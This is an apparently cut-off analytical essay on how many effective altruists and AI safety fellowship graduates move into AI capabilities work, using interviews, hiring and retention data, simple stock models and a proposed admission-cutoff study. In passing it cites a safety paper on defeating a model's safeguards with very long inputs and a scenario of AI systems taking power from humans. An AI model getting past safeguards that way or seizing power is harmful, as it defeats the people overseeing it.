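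New graduates of the safety fellowships may now find it harder to get hired. Junior people made up 27 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 but only 9 per cent in its recent study, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Teams that rely on Claude to write code and find bugs want fewer beginners. Technical hiring still grew overall, but at 9 per cent, an increase of 1,770 technical staff would include only about 160 junior people, and fellowship graduates would be competing with other young engineers for those places.

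## Why do people worried about AI risk take capabilities jobs, and how many leave again?

Nick Joseph runs the team that pretrains Anthropic's models, which is capabilities work under even the narrowest definition, and he got there through effective altruism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he was planning an economics PhD and a career in global poverty when he took an internship at GiveWell. A few people there told him to worry about superintelligent AI instead. He left thinking they were crazy, but he kept arguing with them and felt he lost every debate. After a few years he switched to AI and joined Vicarious, which had set out to build AGI but had since turned towards robotics.

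Through 80,000 Hours' coaching, Joseph met people, at what he thinks was an EA conference, who were among those who urged him to work on AI. The organisation later contacted him while he was at Vicarious and convinced him to move into safety sooner. OpenAI turned him down twice before its safety team hired him. He spent eight months there, mostly studying how models that write code were likely to improve. Then the team's leaders left, most of them to start Anthropic, and he followed. The new company had no code for training models, and Joseph found he was best at making training run faster. He later took over the pretraining team, which then had five people.

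This is unusually good evidence of causation for a single career, since Joseph would probably have started out as an economist if he had never gone to GiveWell. But his advisers were steering him towards safety research. After 80,000 Hours contacted him at Vicarious, he took a job on OpenAI's safety team. A record of that move would list a safety placement but not his later switch to training models at Anthropic.

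### Helping a careful lab stay in front

Joseph defends his job by arguing that safety and capabilities research depend on each other. He cites a paper by Anthropic's safety researchers about a way of defeating a model's safeguards with very long inputs, which they could not have studied until somebody built models that could read such inputs. That is true, but the danger did not exist before those models either, so the example is a better argument for studying new abilities quickly than for creating them.

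His interviewer asked more broadly why Anthropic needed to train the next model when existing ones already offered plenty of valuable safety research. The usual answer is that if less careful companies will build it anyway, a careful company with equally good models can show them how to do it more safely. Joseph hopes Anthropic will set that example. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the company is managing to race to win while still putting safety first. He also rejects the common view that every AI company would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, one careful lab's withdrawal would do little to make the others stop.

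Joe Carlsmith gave similar reasons when he left Open Philanthropy, after nearly seven years, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He thinks the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future is in the double digits, and that no company has an adequate plan for preventing this. But he also thinks today's AI industry would be worse without Anthropic. His choice did not depend entirely on that view, because he believes a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall. His new job is closer to safety than to capabilities work, but a pretraining engineer could make the same argument about Anthropic's effect on the industry.

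Staff at any lab can tell themselves that theirs is the careful one. To test this, Joseph suggests asking the lab's capabilities staff how their work leads to a better outcome, asking safety researchers inside and outside the company whether they agree, and looking at its governance and track record. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, came to doubt this kind of reasoning. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

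More people have publicly explained this motive under their own names than any other. Most of them work at Anthropic, though, and people find it easier to give an altruistic reason than to admit, as Richard Ngo did, that money and prestige also mattered.

### Skills and money first

Some people plan to learn on a capabilities team and move to safety later, but Joseph is sceptical. He thinks only tens of people worked on large language models in 2021, compared with thousands by the time of his interview, so he probably had more potential for impact in 2021, even though he was less skilled. If AGI is five years away, two years spent building skills would also use up 40 per cent of the time left. One of the experts in 80,000 Hours' anonymous survey said that some jobs, such as raising money for a lab or publicising it, do a lot for capabilities but teach little that is useful in safety work.

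The plan also has defenders. On EA's main forum, someone asked angrily why they kept meeting so many capabilities researchers. Another participant replied that capabilities work was the best way for many people to gain skills, and that a career split evenly between capabilities and safety was probably much better than one spent outside AI. The first person doubted that most of these researchers ever moved to safety work. Neither gave any figures, and the evidence for this route consists of remarks like these.

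Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares partly because he could donate them, but also for security, freedom and helping his family. An Anthropic employee who commented on his post said that the company matches donations three to one for relatively early staff, on up to half of their equity, and one to one for later recruits, on up to a quarter. Terms like these give a donor a good reason to choose Anthropic over a bank, but not to choose pretraining over safety research, since Anthropic's safety staff receive equity too.

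### When safety jobs are scarce

In a forum discussion of university AI safety groups, one participant knew of people who had gone through such programmes, couldn't or wouldn't find safety jobs, and ended up working on capabilities. Another knew recent graduates who were applying for safety and capabilities jobs at the same time. A third had heard that fellows at MATS talked or joked about having to work on capabilities if they didn't get safety jobs. These are second-hand accounts from a few years ago. They show that people thought of capabilities work as a fallback, but not how many took it.

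Interviews from late 2025 help to explain the shortage. MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported that too few senior people could supervise beginners, so even organisations with money hired mainly people who needed little guidance. They said AI tools were making this worse, because experienced engineers could spot badly designed machine-written code while junior ones often accepted it. Organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. The study summarises interviewees' impressions and did not count vacancies or follow unsuccessful applicants.

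Those applicants may not find it easier to join a frontier lab's capabilities team, since Anthropic, at least, now hires few junior engineers. A beginner who gives up on finding safety work seems more likely to end up at a smaller AI company or in ordinary software work. Some of those jobs are capabilities work too, but a count limited to the biggest labs would miss them.

### Moves between teams inside a lab

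The interviews by MATS Research also cover hiring within the labs, where safety researchers develop ideas and engineers in separate roles put them into products. One of these engineers might have to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. Labs fill these roles largely with engineers they already employ, who know the company's systems. Outsiders can't easily learn the work elsewhere.

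Most of the moves described in the study are therefore from general engineering towards safety. But this way of hiring also gives safety-minded engineers a reason to take capabilities jobs. An engineer who wants to build safeguards into a real product may have to join an ordinary engineering team first and hope to transfer, and if she never does, she remains a capabilities engineer. The study doesn't report how often this happens, or how often engineers move from safety to general engineering.

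Safety staff can also do capabilities work without changing jobs, and a count based on job titles would miss this. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that, before Anthropic launched its Opus model, his team lacked the people for a critical research project. He asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team worked on the project for the next two weeks. This reassured Joseph that he was "maybe not doing evil", because the safety team also thought Anthropic had to stay at the frontier.

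Lasting moves out of safety teams are harder to document. Paul Christiano described some colleagues at OpenAI moving from RLHF research to applying it to products, but a few such accounts can't show how common these moves are.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

People can also stop believing that AI is very dangerous, or turn out never to have believed it. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at the research institute Epoch AI, announced a start-up called Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces for training AI systems, which is capabilities work under the narrow definition, and its aim was to automate the whole economy.

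Epoch AI had received money from Open Philanthropy and had advertised for donors and staff on EA's main forum, so many readers felt betrayed. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Other critics said the founders had accepted money meant for making AI safer and were now using what they had learned to speed up its development.

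It is not clear that the founders had changed their minds. Erdil and Besiroglu did not expect AGI before about 2045 and thought a sudden explosion in machine intelligence was implausible. In 2023, however, Barnett described a future in which humans gradually cede power to AI systems that later stop obeying them, and called it somewhat likely and "very bad". By 2025 he was arguing for faster progress because medical advances could save billions of lives. A critic who compared the two statements thought Barnett was making excuses for his company. Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than the comparison suggested. He still opposed AI systems taking power by force, and said he should have distinguished this from people handing over power peacefully, which he thought would probably be good.

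The founders later answered their critics at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), where they complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for them to respond to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the founders' beliefs are wrong, but in *You Better Mechanize* he found their decision easy to explain, calling it "highly overdetermined" given those beliefs.

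Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, the institute they had left, is a clearer example of someone changing his mind. He said he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more, and he supported faster development partly because it might come in time to help his older relatives. He also said that his staff held a range of views. A funder that assumes everyone at an organisation it supports shares its worries will therefore mistake some people for defectors when they never shared those worries. The three founders belong in the pipeline if it is defined by funding, but probably not if it is defined by belief.

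### Who leaves, and where do they go?

Coxon's career included several kinds of exit. He had signed Giving What We Can's pledge and, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, had spent part of his early adulthood among London's rationalists, though he was never a major figure among AI safety advocates. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he worked on pretraining at OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He did more pretraining there, then switched to safety research a week before he resigned on 8 September.

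Coxon continued to do capabilities work after leaving OpenAI. He stopped while he was still at Anthropic, which few outsiders would have known, and left the company a week later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, although Axios notes that he kept his equity in OpenAI.

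In the past few years, several other researchers have publicly resigned and warned about the race to build AI. Fortune (2026) reports that most of this criticism was aimed at OpenAI, while Anthropic had largely avoided it. But many of the best-known departures were not from capabilities teams. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that spring and later led a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, had worked on governance. Both would count as leaving lab jobs under the broad definition, but neither is evidence that pretraining engineers return to safety work.

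Many people share Coxon's fears and stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers play down their fears in the press but admit them in private. He thinks researchers carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, an Anthropic employee who holds equity in the company thought that other pressures, including a secure, high-status job and the views of colleagues, had much more influence than the value of the shares.

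We can't estimate the share of people who leave each year from news reports, because these cover people who announce their reasons and omit the engineer who quietly transfers to a safety team or takes a government job. Calculating an exit rate requires a list of everyone who entered, including those who stayed. As a very rough comparison, four of OpenAI's 11 founders were still there after about eight and a half years, equivalent to a steady loss of about 11 per cent a year. But founders are unusual employees, and several of those who left went on to build AI elsewhere.

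### How exits limit the stock

Even a modest exit rate puts a ceiling on the number of people in capabilities work. Suppose that 20 people from EA or the safety programmes enter it every year, and that 10 per cent of those already there leave it:

next year's stock = 0.9 × this year's stock + 20

The stock levels off at 200 people, because 10 per cent of 200 is 20, so as many people leave each year as join. Starting from nobody, it would reach about 82 people after five years, 130 after ten and 176 after twenty. With the same inflow, it would level off at 400 people if 5 per cent left each year, and at 80 if 25 per cent did.

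The figure of 200 happens to match the central estimate for the three largest labs, but that doesn't confirm either assumed rate, because 50 entrants a year and an exit rate of 25 per cent would produce the same stock. The model is more useful for checking people's stated plans. If all 20 entrants each year left after two years to use their skills in safety work, only about 40 would be in capabilities jobs at any time, and a stock of 200 would need 100 entrants a year.

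It also matters where people go when they leave. If the number of people worried about AI risk who work in capabilities jobs stays at 200, 20 join and 20 leave each year. If five of those who leave move to safety, policy or advocacy, the return flow is a quarter of the inflow. The other 15 may have retired, changed industry or founded companies.

The people who leave may also be more worried than those who stay. One forum participant hoped that many safety-minded people would work on capabilities at the big labs, but feared that the most worried would feel the most pressure to leave. Suppose half of the 200 are very worried and leave at 20 per cent a year, while the others leave at 5 per cent. If nobody joined for five years, about 33 of the very worried and 77 of the others would remain. The very worried would then make up 30 per cent of the group, down from 50 per cent, even though nobody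 had changed their mind.

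## Do they differ from other machine-learning graduates?

Graduates of AI safety programmes are much less likely than other machine-learning graduates to do capabilities work of any kind, but probably much more likely to work at a frontier lab. It is less clear whether they are more likely to do capabilities work at a frontier lab. They probably are when compared with everyone who has a relevant degree, but perhaps not when compared with people who have equally strong research records.

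These comparisons use programme alumni because far better career data exist for them than for effective altruists in general.

### Where do other graduates go?

About six in ten new computing PhDs in the United States go into industry. For the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, university departments reported the first jobs of 1,515 people who earned doctorates in 2024–25. Of these, 935 (61.7 per cent) had gone into industry and 488 (32.2 per cent) had stayed in academia. The destinations of another 578 were unknown, so the true share in industry could be anywhere from 45 to 72 per cent. Among 63 departments that reported every year, the Association found that industry's share fell from 63 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2024, then recovered to 61 per cent.

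Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses earlier rounds of the same survey to count AI doctorates separately. In the United States and Canada, 288 new AI doctorates went into industry in 2024, or about 63 per cent of the total, while 145 went into academia. Between 2022 and 2024, the number entering industry barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number entering academia nearly doubled. Industry's share therefore fell by about 12 percentage points, although the report's summary describes it as flat.

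Payroll records show a similar pattern among researchers at all career stages. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census data on their jobs. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. Pay is an obvious attraction. By 2021 the top 1 per cent of earners among AI researchers in industry made about $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 per cent in academia, both in 2015 dollars.

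But a job in industry isn't necessarily a capabilities job. Akcigit and colleagues count everyone who works outside a university as working in industry, so a safety researcher at a non-profit is in the same category as a pretraining engineer. And some of the academics invent training methods that the labs adopt.

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers a closer measure. It estimates that the United States had about 519,000 AI developers in March 2026. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to pick out adverts for jobs that involve designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI systems. They then assumed that such jobs made up the same share of each occupation's jobs as of its adverts. CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, would have given nearly 28 million. The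 new figure is much more useful here because it excludes people who merely use AI tools, but the assumption is untested for AI jobs.

Many of these 519,000 people build systems for banks or hospitals and never touch a frontier model, so counting them all as capabilities workers requires a looser definition than the narrow or middle one. The total also includes a few safety researchers. The 373 safety staff whom Parmy Olson counted at four labs would be less than 0.1 per cent of it, and even 2,000 technical safety researchers nationwide would be only 0.4 per cent. An ordinary machine-learning graduate is therefore very unlikely to enter safety work, although neither the Taulbee Survey nor CSET directly measures the share who do.

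### How many reach a frontier lab?

Graduate surveys don't list employers, but the size of the frontier labs limits the share of graduates who can work at them. According to Stanford HAI, US universities awarded about 121,000 bachelor's degrees, 95,000 master's degrees and 6,000 doctorates in 2024 in subjects related to AI software, a category that includes programming and applied mathematics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have roughly 8,300 technical staff. If all of them had graduated in that class, they would make up 3.7 per cent of it. Spread over five classes of the same size, they would make up about 0.75 per cent. The real share is probably lower, because many lab employees studied in other countries.

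A wider definition of a frontier lab would not change this much. The data company Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Even if all 20,900 worked in the United States, they would be only 4 per cent of CSET's total.

People with doctorates have better odds of joining a frontier lab. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. Among those with doctorates, the share who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM after graduating rose from 5 per cent in 2005 to 11 per cent in 2020. Some of them joined Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns, but most jobs at the six companies were not at a frontier lab. The six do not include OpenAI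 or Anthropic, which are much larger now than in 2020. For people with doctorates and strong publications in AI, the chance of joining a frontier lab today could plausibly be several per cent or more.

Data on first jobs also omit people who join the labs later. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, lists Google, Meta, Stripe, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies Anthropic hires from most often. A graduate survey would record someone who joined Meta in 2022 and Anthropic in 2026 only as having gone into industry. Surveys of new doctorates also omit students who leave a PhD for a job. Fortune (2025) quotes the view that there is "no reason to force them to keep going" if they can already get the job they want.

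### How worried are other researchers?

Concern about AI catastrophe is common outside the safety community too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The survey dates from 2023, before much of the recent progress, and most of the people invited did not reply.

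Many researchers would refuse some kinds of work. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while very few strongly opposed work on military logistics software. But a researcher who would never build a weapon may have no objection to pretraining a chatbot, so these answers are weak evidence about who would turn down a job at a frontier lab.

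If roughly four in ten published AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction, and about six in ten work in industry, many people must hold that view while working in ordinary AI jobs. Programme alumni may therefore differ from their peers more in what they do about the risk than in whether they believe in it.

### How long do lab staff stay?

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through a large database of professionals, calculated how many employees remained at each lab two years after joining. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the figures for people hired between 2021 and early 2023: 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. If people leave at a constant rate, a two-year retention of R implies that a share of

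1 − √R

leaves each year. That is about 11 per cent at Anthropic, 12 per cent at Google DeepMind, 18 per cent at OpenAI and 20 per cent at Meta. At those rates, half of a group of new employees would be gone after about six years at Anthropic and three and a half at OpenAI.

Conditions have changed since those people joined, especially at Google DeepMind. In the spring of 2023, it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it hired only about two, according to Nolan. Anthropic's ratio was 22 to 1 in 2025. But these ratios depend heavily on how fast a lab is growing, so they don't show how long people stay. A lab with 1,000 employees that hires 1,100 and loses 50 has a ratio of 22 to 1. If it hires 100 and still loses 50, the ratio falls to 2 to 1, even though the same share of its original staff has left.

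Leaving a lab also does not necessarily mean leaving capabilities work. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. If 12 per cent of its staff leave each year and 60 per cent of them join one of those three competitors, only about 5 per cent leave these four companies altogether, and some of those start their own AI companies. A forecast based on company retention figures would therefore underestimate how many people will work on capabilities in the future.

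None of these figures covers people from EA or the safety programmes separately. Anthropic's high retention might partly reflect its early employees' belief in its mission, but those employees also owned shares that were rising very quickly in value.

### Three comparisons that can disagree

Programme alumni can be compared with other machine-learning graduates by the share who work in any capabilities job, in any role at a frontier lab, or in a capabilities role at a frontier lab. Which group has the higher share can depend on the measure, as the following example of 1,000 alumni and 1,000 other graduates shows.

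Suppose that 750 of the alumni do safety work, including 150 at frontier labs. Another 80 do capabilities work, including 50 at frontier labs, and the remaining 170 are studying, unemployed or working in other fields. Suppose also that 500 of the other graduates do capabilities work in CSET's loose sense, including 10 at frontier labs, and that five more work at the labs in safety, security or other roles.

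| Outcome, per 1,000 people | Alumni | Other graduates | Alumni rate relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any capabilities job | 80 | 500 | About one-sixth |
| Frontier lab, any role | 200 | 15 | 13 times |
| Frontier lab, capabilities role | 50 | 10 | 5 times |

The inputs are assumptions, but several have some support. Eighty in 1,000 falls within the 4 to 10 per cent range for MATS, and 50 in 1,000 is close to Christopher Clay's 4.5 per cent for nine fellowships. Ten in 1,000 is slightly above the estimate based on five graduating classes. The 500 is a guess informed by the share of doctorates who enter industry, and the figure of 150 alumni on the labs' safety teams is a guess with less support.

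The first and third rows differ because the share in a capabilities role at a frontier lab is a product:

share in frontier capabilities = c × f

where c is the share of the group in any capabilities job and f is the fraction of those jobs that are at frontier labs. For alumni this is 0.08 × 0.625 = 0.05, and for other graduates it is 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. Other graduates are about six times as likely to do capabilities work, but alumni who do it are about 31 times as likely to do it at a frontier lab. This is plausible, since someone who spent months studying the dangers of very capable models is more likely to be drawn to a lab than to a bank's fraud-detection team. A programme's defenders can quote the first row of the table and its critics the last, and both would be right.

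The evidence for the first comparison is fairly strong. MATS says that 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security, so at most 20 per cent have any other kind of job. Even if only half of the computing doctorates in industry develop AI, they make up about 30 per cent of all computing doctorates with known jobs. The result could also hold under the broad definition, which would put 230 alumni and 505 other graduates in capabilities work in the example. However, it depends on MATS's own classification of jobs outside the labs, and shorter courses may have quite different results.

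Alumni also seem much more likely than other graduates to work at a frontier lab in some role. Clay's 4.5 per cent is already several times the rough figure for all graduates, and it excludes fellows who are explicitly on safety teams, so the share in any lab job must be higher. But this gap reflects how rare lab jobs are among graduates in general more than it reflects any effect of a fellowship.

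### Who would be a fair comparison group?

The labs and the fellowships look for many of the same people. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each additional AI paper before graduation was associated with a 0.5 percentage point increase in the chance of working for one of the six big technology companies, which is about 7 per cent of the average chance. A fellowship that prefers applicants with publications will therefore have alumni who would have done well in the job market without the fellowship.

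Location matters too, because MATS and ARENA bring people to Berkeley and London, where they meet lab employees and can apply for local jobs without moving. Applicants were also already interested in advanced AI, unlike most people with a degree in applied mathematics.

Age and qualifications probably bias the comparison in the opposite direction. The median AI researcher in industry was 37 in the Census data, about ten years older than the typical MATS fellow, and few fellows have a doctorate. Comparing fellows with people so much older could make the fellowship seem to keep fellows out of the labs, when in fact they lack the experience the labs want.

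Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be the best comparison group, because they wanted the same fellowship and had similar records. Classmates would be easier to find. Carnegie Mellon University says, citing Business Insider, that it is one of the five most common universities among OpenAI's staff. A fellow who studied there should be compared with people from the same course and year, because they too had an unusually good chance of joining OpenAI. The classmates would still differ from the fellow in how much they cared about AI risk.

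A third possible comparison group is people with similar publications, and Miserocchi and colleagues show how such a comparison can work. They studied about 18,000 researchers who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers, so they could compare authors whose papers had received similar scores. They also gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in job history and demographics. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years.

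Before reweighting, the estimated effect over three years was only 2.4 points. The raw comparison had understated the effect of a publication, so a raw comparison of alumni with other graduates does not necessarily exaggerate the effect of a fellowship. Acceptance moved male students towards the big companies and female students towards academic posts, so a comparison group for fellows should have the same proportion of men.

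MATS's surveys, ARENA's reports and Clay's career histories include none of these groups, so the third comparison remains open. Alumni are probably several times as likely as all graduates to do capabilities work at a frontier lab, but in the example the difference would disappear if 10 per cent of the other graduates' capabilities jobs were at frontier labs instead of 2 per cent. That could well be true of people with strong publications in AI. A study modelled on the ICLR comparison could test this, but it would have to add OpenAI and Anthropic to the list of employers and look up which team each person joined. Otherwise it would count a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and an engineer on Google's advertising systems as the same result.

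## How could the flow and its cause be measured properly?

Most of the evidence that EA and its programmes change people's careers comes from asking those people what influenced them. In a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, 60 per cent of the 329 respondents listed a programme or organisation that the funder was supporting among their four main influences. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, university groups and 80,000 Hours were the most common answers, followed by EA's conferences (12 per cent) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11 per cent). Only six people named MATS, partly because the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the programme was new.

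The respondents included lab employees, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers, but all of them were in or near work on catastrophic risk. A sample chosen by outcome can't show how much a programme changed that outcome.

Suppose 400 people work on AI safety, and 100 of them came from university groups with 1,000 members in total, so one member in ten entered the field. If the other 300 came from 3,000 similar students outside the groups, those students entered at the same rate, and membership made no visible difference. If they came from 30,000 such students, members were ten times as likely to enter. A survey of the 400 would find in both cases that a quarter came from university groups. Its result would also be the same whether five members or 200 had joined pretraining teams, because it would not reach people on those teams.

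The funder's previous survey, in 2020, had a similar design. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes a sample of people doing, or interested in, work meant to improve the long-term future, with a preference for those likely to have been influenced fairly recently. This made sense for a funder that wanted to know which of its current grants were working, but it made the sample less representative of everyone the grants had reached.

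In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which covered effective altruists in general, 32 per cent said the charity evaluator GiveWell was among the largest influences on their ability to do good. GiveWell is not among the commonly named influences in Coefficient Giving's 2023 table. The two surveys sampled different groups and worded the question differently, so neither ranking can be taken to represent the movement as a whole.

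Some people do try to say what they would have done otherwise, and they describe different kinds of effect. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Asya Bergal that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, thought that friends in Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously perhaps six months sooner. But Bergal picked people whose work she considered valuable, so an engineer whom the same workshops had prepared for a capabilities job was unlikely to be included.

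### What the programmes publish

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited what 17 talent programmes publish about their results. The programmes included MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic's own fellowship. She used AI tools to find the figures, then checked each one against the programme's own page.

| Published information | Programmes out of 17 |
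|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcomes chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind the claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

Programmes that mentioned what participants would otherwise have done relied on participants' own accounts. BlueDot Impact said that a quarter of its graduates took "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research programme, claimed that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but only in recruitment posts. Thomas-Walters found that MATS and ARENA, which publish proper reports, gave more modest figures and discussed their limitations.

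Cause is hard to establish even from the better reports. In MATS's alumni survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining those answers makes the effect look more certain than it is, because "possibly" is a weak claim. Thomas-Walters found it more striking that 30 per cent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people that keen are the most likely to have reached safety research on their own.

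Her audit covers what programmes publish, which may be less than they or their funders know. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results. He suspected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Other participants urged the funder to publish its analyses, since outsiders can't check private ones. The audit prompted ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, to publish its own assessment, with a response rate, costs and caveats. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

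According to Thomas-Walters, a placement enlarges the safety field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the job. By the same reasoning, a programme adds to capabilities work only if its graduate would otherwise have done something else and the lab would otherwise have hired someone weaker. Researchers can test the first condition by following applicants' careers. The second requires information from employers, and Thomas-Walters suggested asking them, when they make a hire, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied.

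### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Fellowships reject most of their applicants, and according to Thomas-Walters they score them and keep their contact details. She proposed comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. Evaluators call the full version a regression discontinuity design, and it works as follows:

1. Take the scores from past application rounds and find the admission line.
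2. Select applicants from a narrow band on each side.
3. Look up everyone's job at a fixed time after the decision. Thomas-Walters suggested 18 months.
4. Estimate how the outcome changes with the score on each side, and measure the jump at the line.

The method assumes that people just above and just below the line were much alike before the decision. Thomas-Walters supported this with a comparison of a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers. The average rating hardly moved, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest was first rated "below average". If early judgements are this noisy, a difference of a few tenths of a point near the line probably reflects luck more than talent.

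Her main proposed outcome was full-time safety work. A study of the pipeline would add capabilities work as a separate outcome, because someone who doesn't work in safety may not work in capabilities either, but may, for example, teach mathematics.

Some rejected applicants join another fellowship, and some successful ones turn down their place. The standard correction divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in attendance:

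effect = (C₁ − C₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

Here C₁ and C₀ are the shares in capabilities work just above and just below the line, and A₁ and A₀ are the shares who attended any fellowship. Suppose 6 per cent of those just above the line do capabilities work and 90 per cent attended a fellowship, while the figures just below it are 9 and 30 per cent. The estimated effect is −3 divided by 0.6, or −5 percentage points. The fellowships would have kept some people out of capabilities work, even though 6 per cent of those just above the line went into it.

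This result would apply only to people near the line. Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that organisers run a programme mainly for its three best participants, who may achieve more than the other dozen combined. Thomas-Walters answered a similar point by saying that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. That is plausible, but frontier labs presumably compete hardest for these same applicants, so a threshold study could find no effect near the line and still miss a large effect on whether the best applicants go into capabilities work.

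### The argument over whether to do it

Kidd's first objection was that MATS aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, and does not claim that all of them would have failed without it. He thinks the strongest applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option. This suggests MATS was their best option when they accepted, though it doesn't show where they would have been two years later. Thomas-Walters pointed out that speed can be measured too. In MATS's survey, 10 per cent of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. A study could compare how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed out take to get their first safety job.

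His other objections were mainly to a bolder proposal from a participant with a background in global health. This was to admit people by lottery for one round:

1. Identify, say, 200 applicants who are good enough for 100 places, and tell them in advance how the selection will work.
2. Draw the 100 fellows at random.
3. Follow all 200 for several years, whether or not they attended.

A lottery would include the best applicants as well as those near the admission cutoff, and chance alone would determine who was admitted. Its proposer noted that it might show whether the programme causes fewer people to enter capabilities work, which no survey of alumni can do.

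Kidd thought the drawbacks were too great. He expects AGI within a few years and said every cohort counts, so even slightly weaker fellows could waste the time of the field's best mentors. The mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept people drawn by lot. He also said the programme's most important results, such as new organisations and leading jobs, usually take six to 18 months to appear.

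Other participants disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One thought it harsh to reject the top applicant by chance at a critical point in their career. Another replied that rankings among good applicants are mostly noise, and suggested giving those who lost the draw a certificate saying they had qualified.

Kidd's objections are strong against a lottery but much weaker against a study of past rounds. Thomas-Walters observed that such a study would not change who gets in or require any mentor to accept an unwanted fellow. The delay has already passed for people who applied in 2023 or 2024. The mentors' role does complicate the design, because if each mentor chooses separately, the programme may have no single admission cutoff. Researchers could instead compare the last person chosen from each mentor's shortlist with the first person passed over.

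Kidd also argued that judging a safety programme takes expertise that ordinary evaluators lack, because nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and experts disagree even about whether RLHF helped. To measure the pipeline, an evaluator only has to find out what job each person does and classify it, without deciding how much that job changed the risk.

Critics of the pipeline say that the programmes do harm by training people for the labs. One sceptic dismissed attempts to measure this, arguing that the programmes plainly work, or at worst do no harm, but offered no evidence against the critics' claim.

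### How many people a study needs

Capabilities jobs are uncommon among alumni, so a study needs large groups to detect a difference. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

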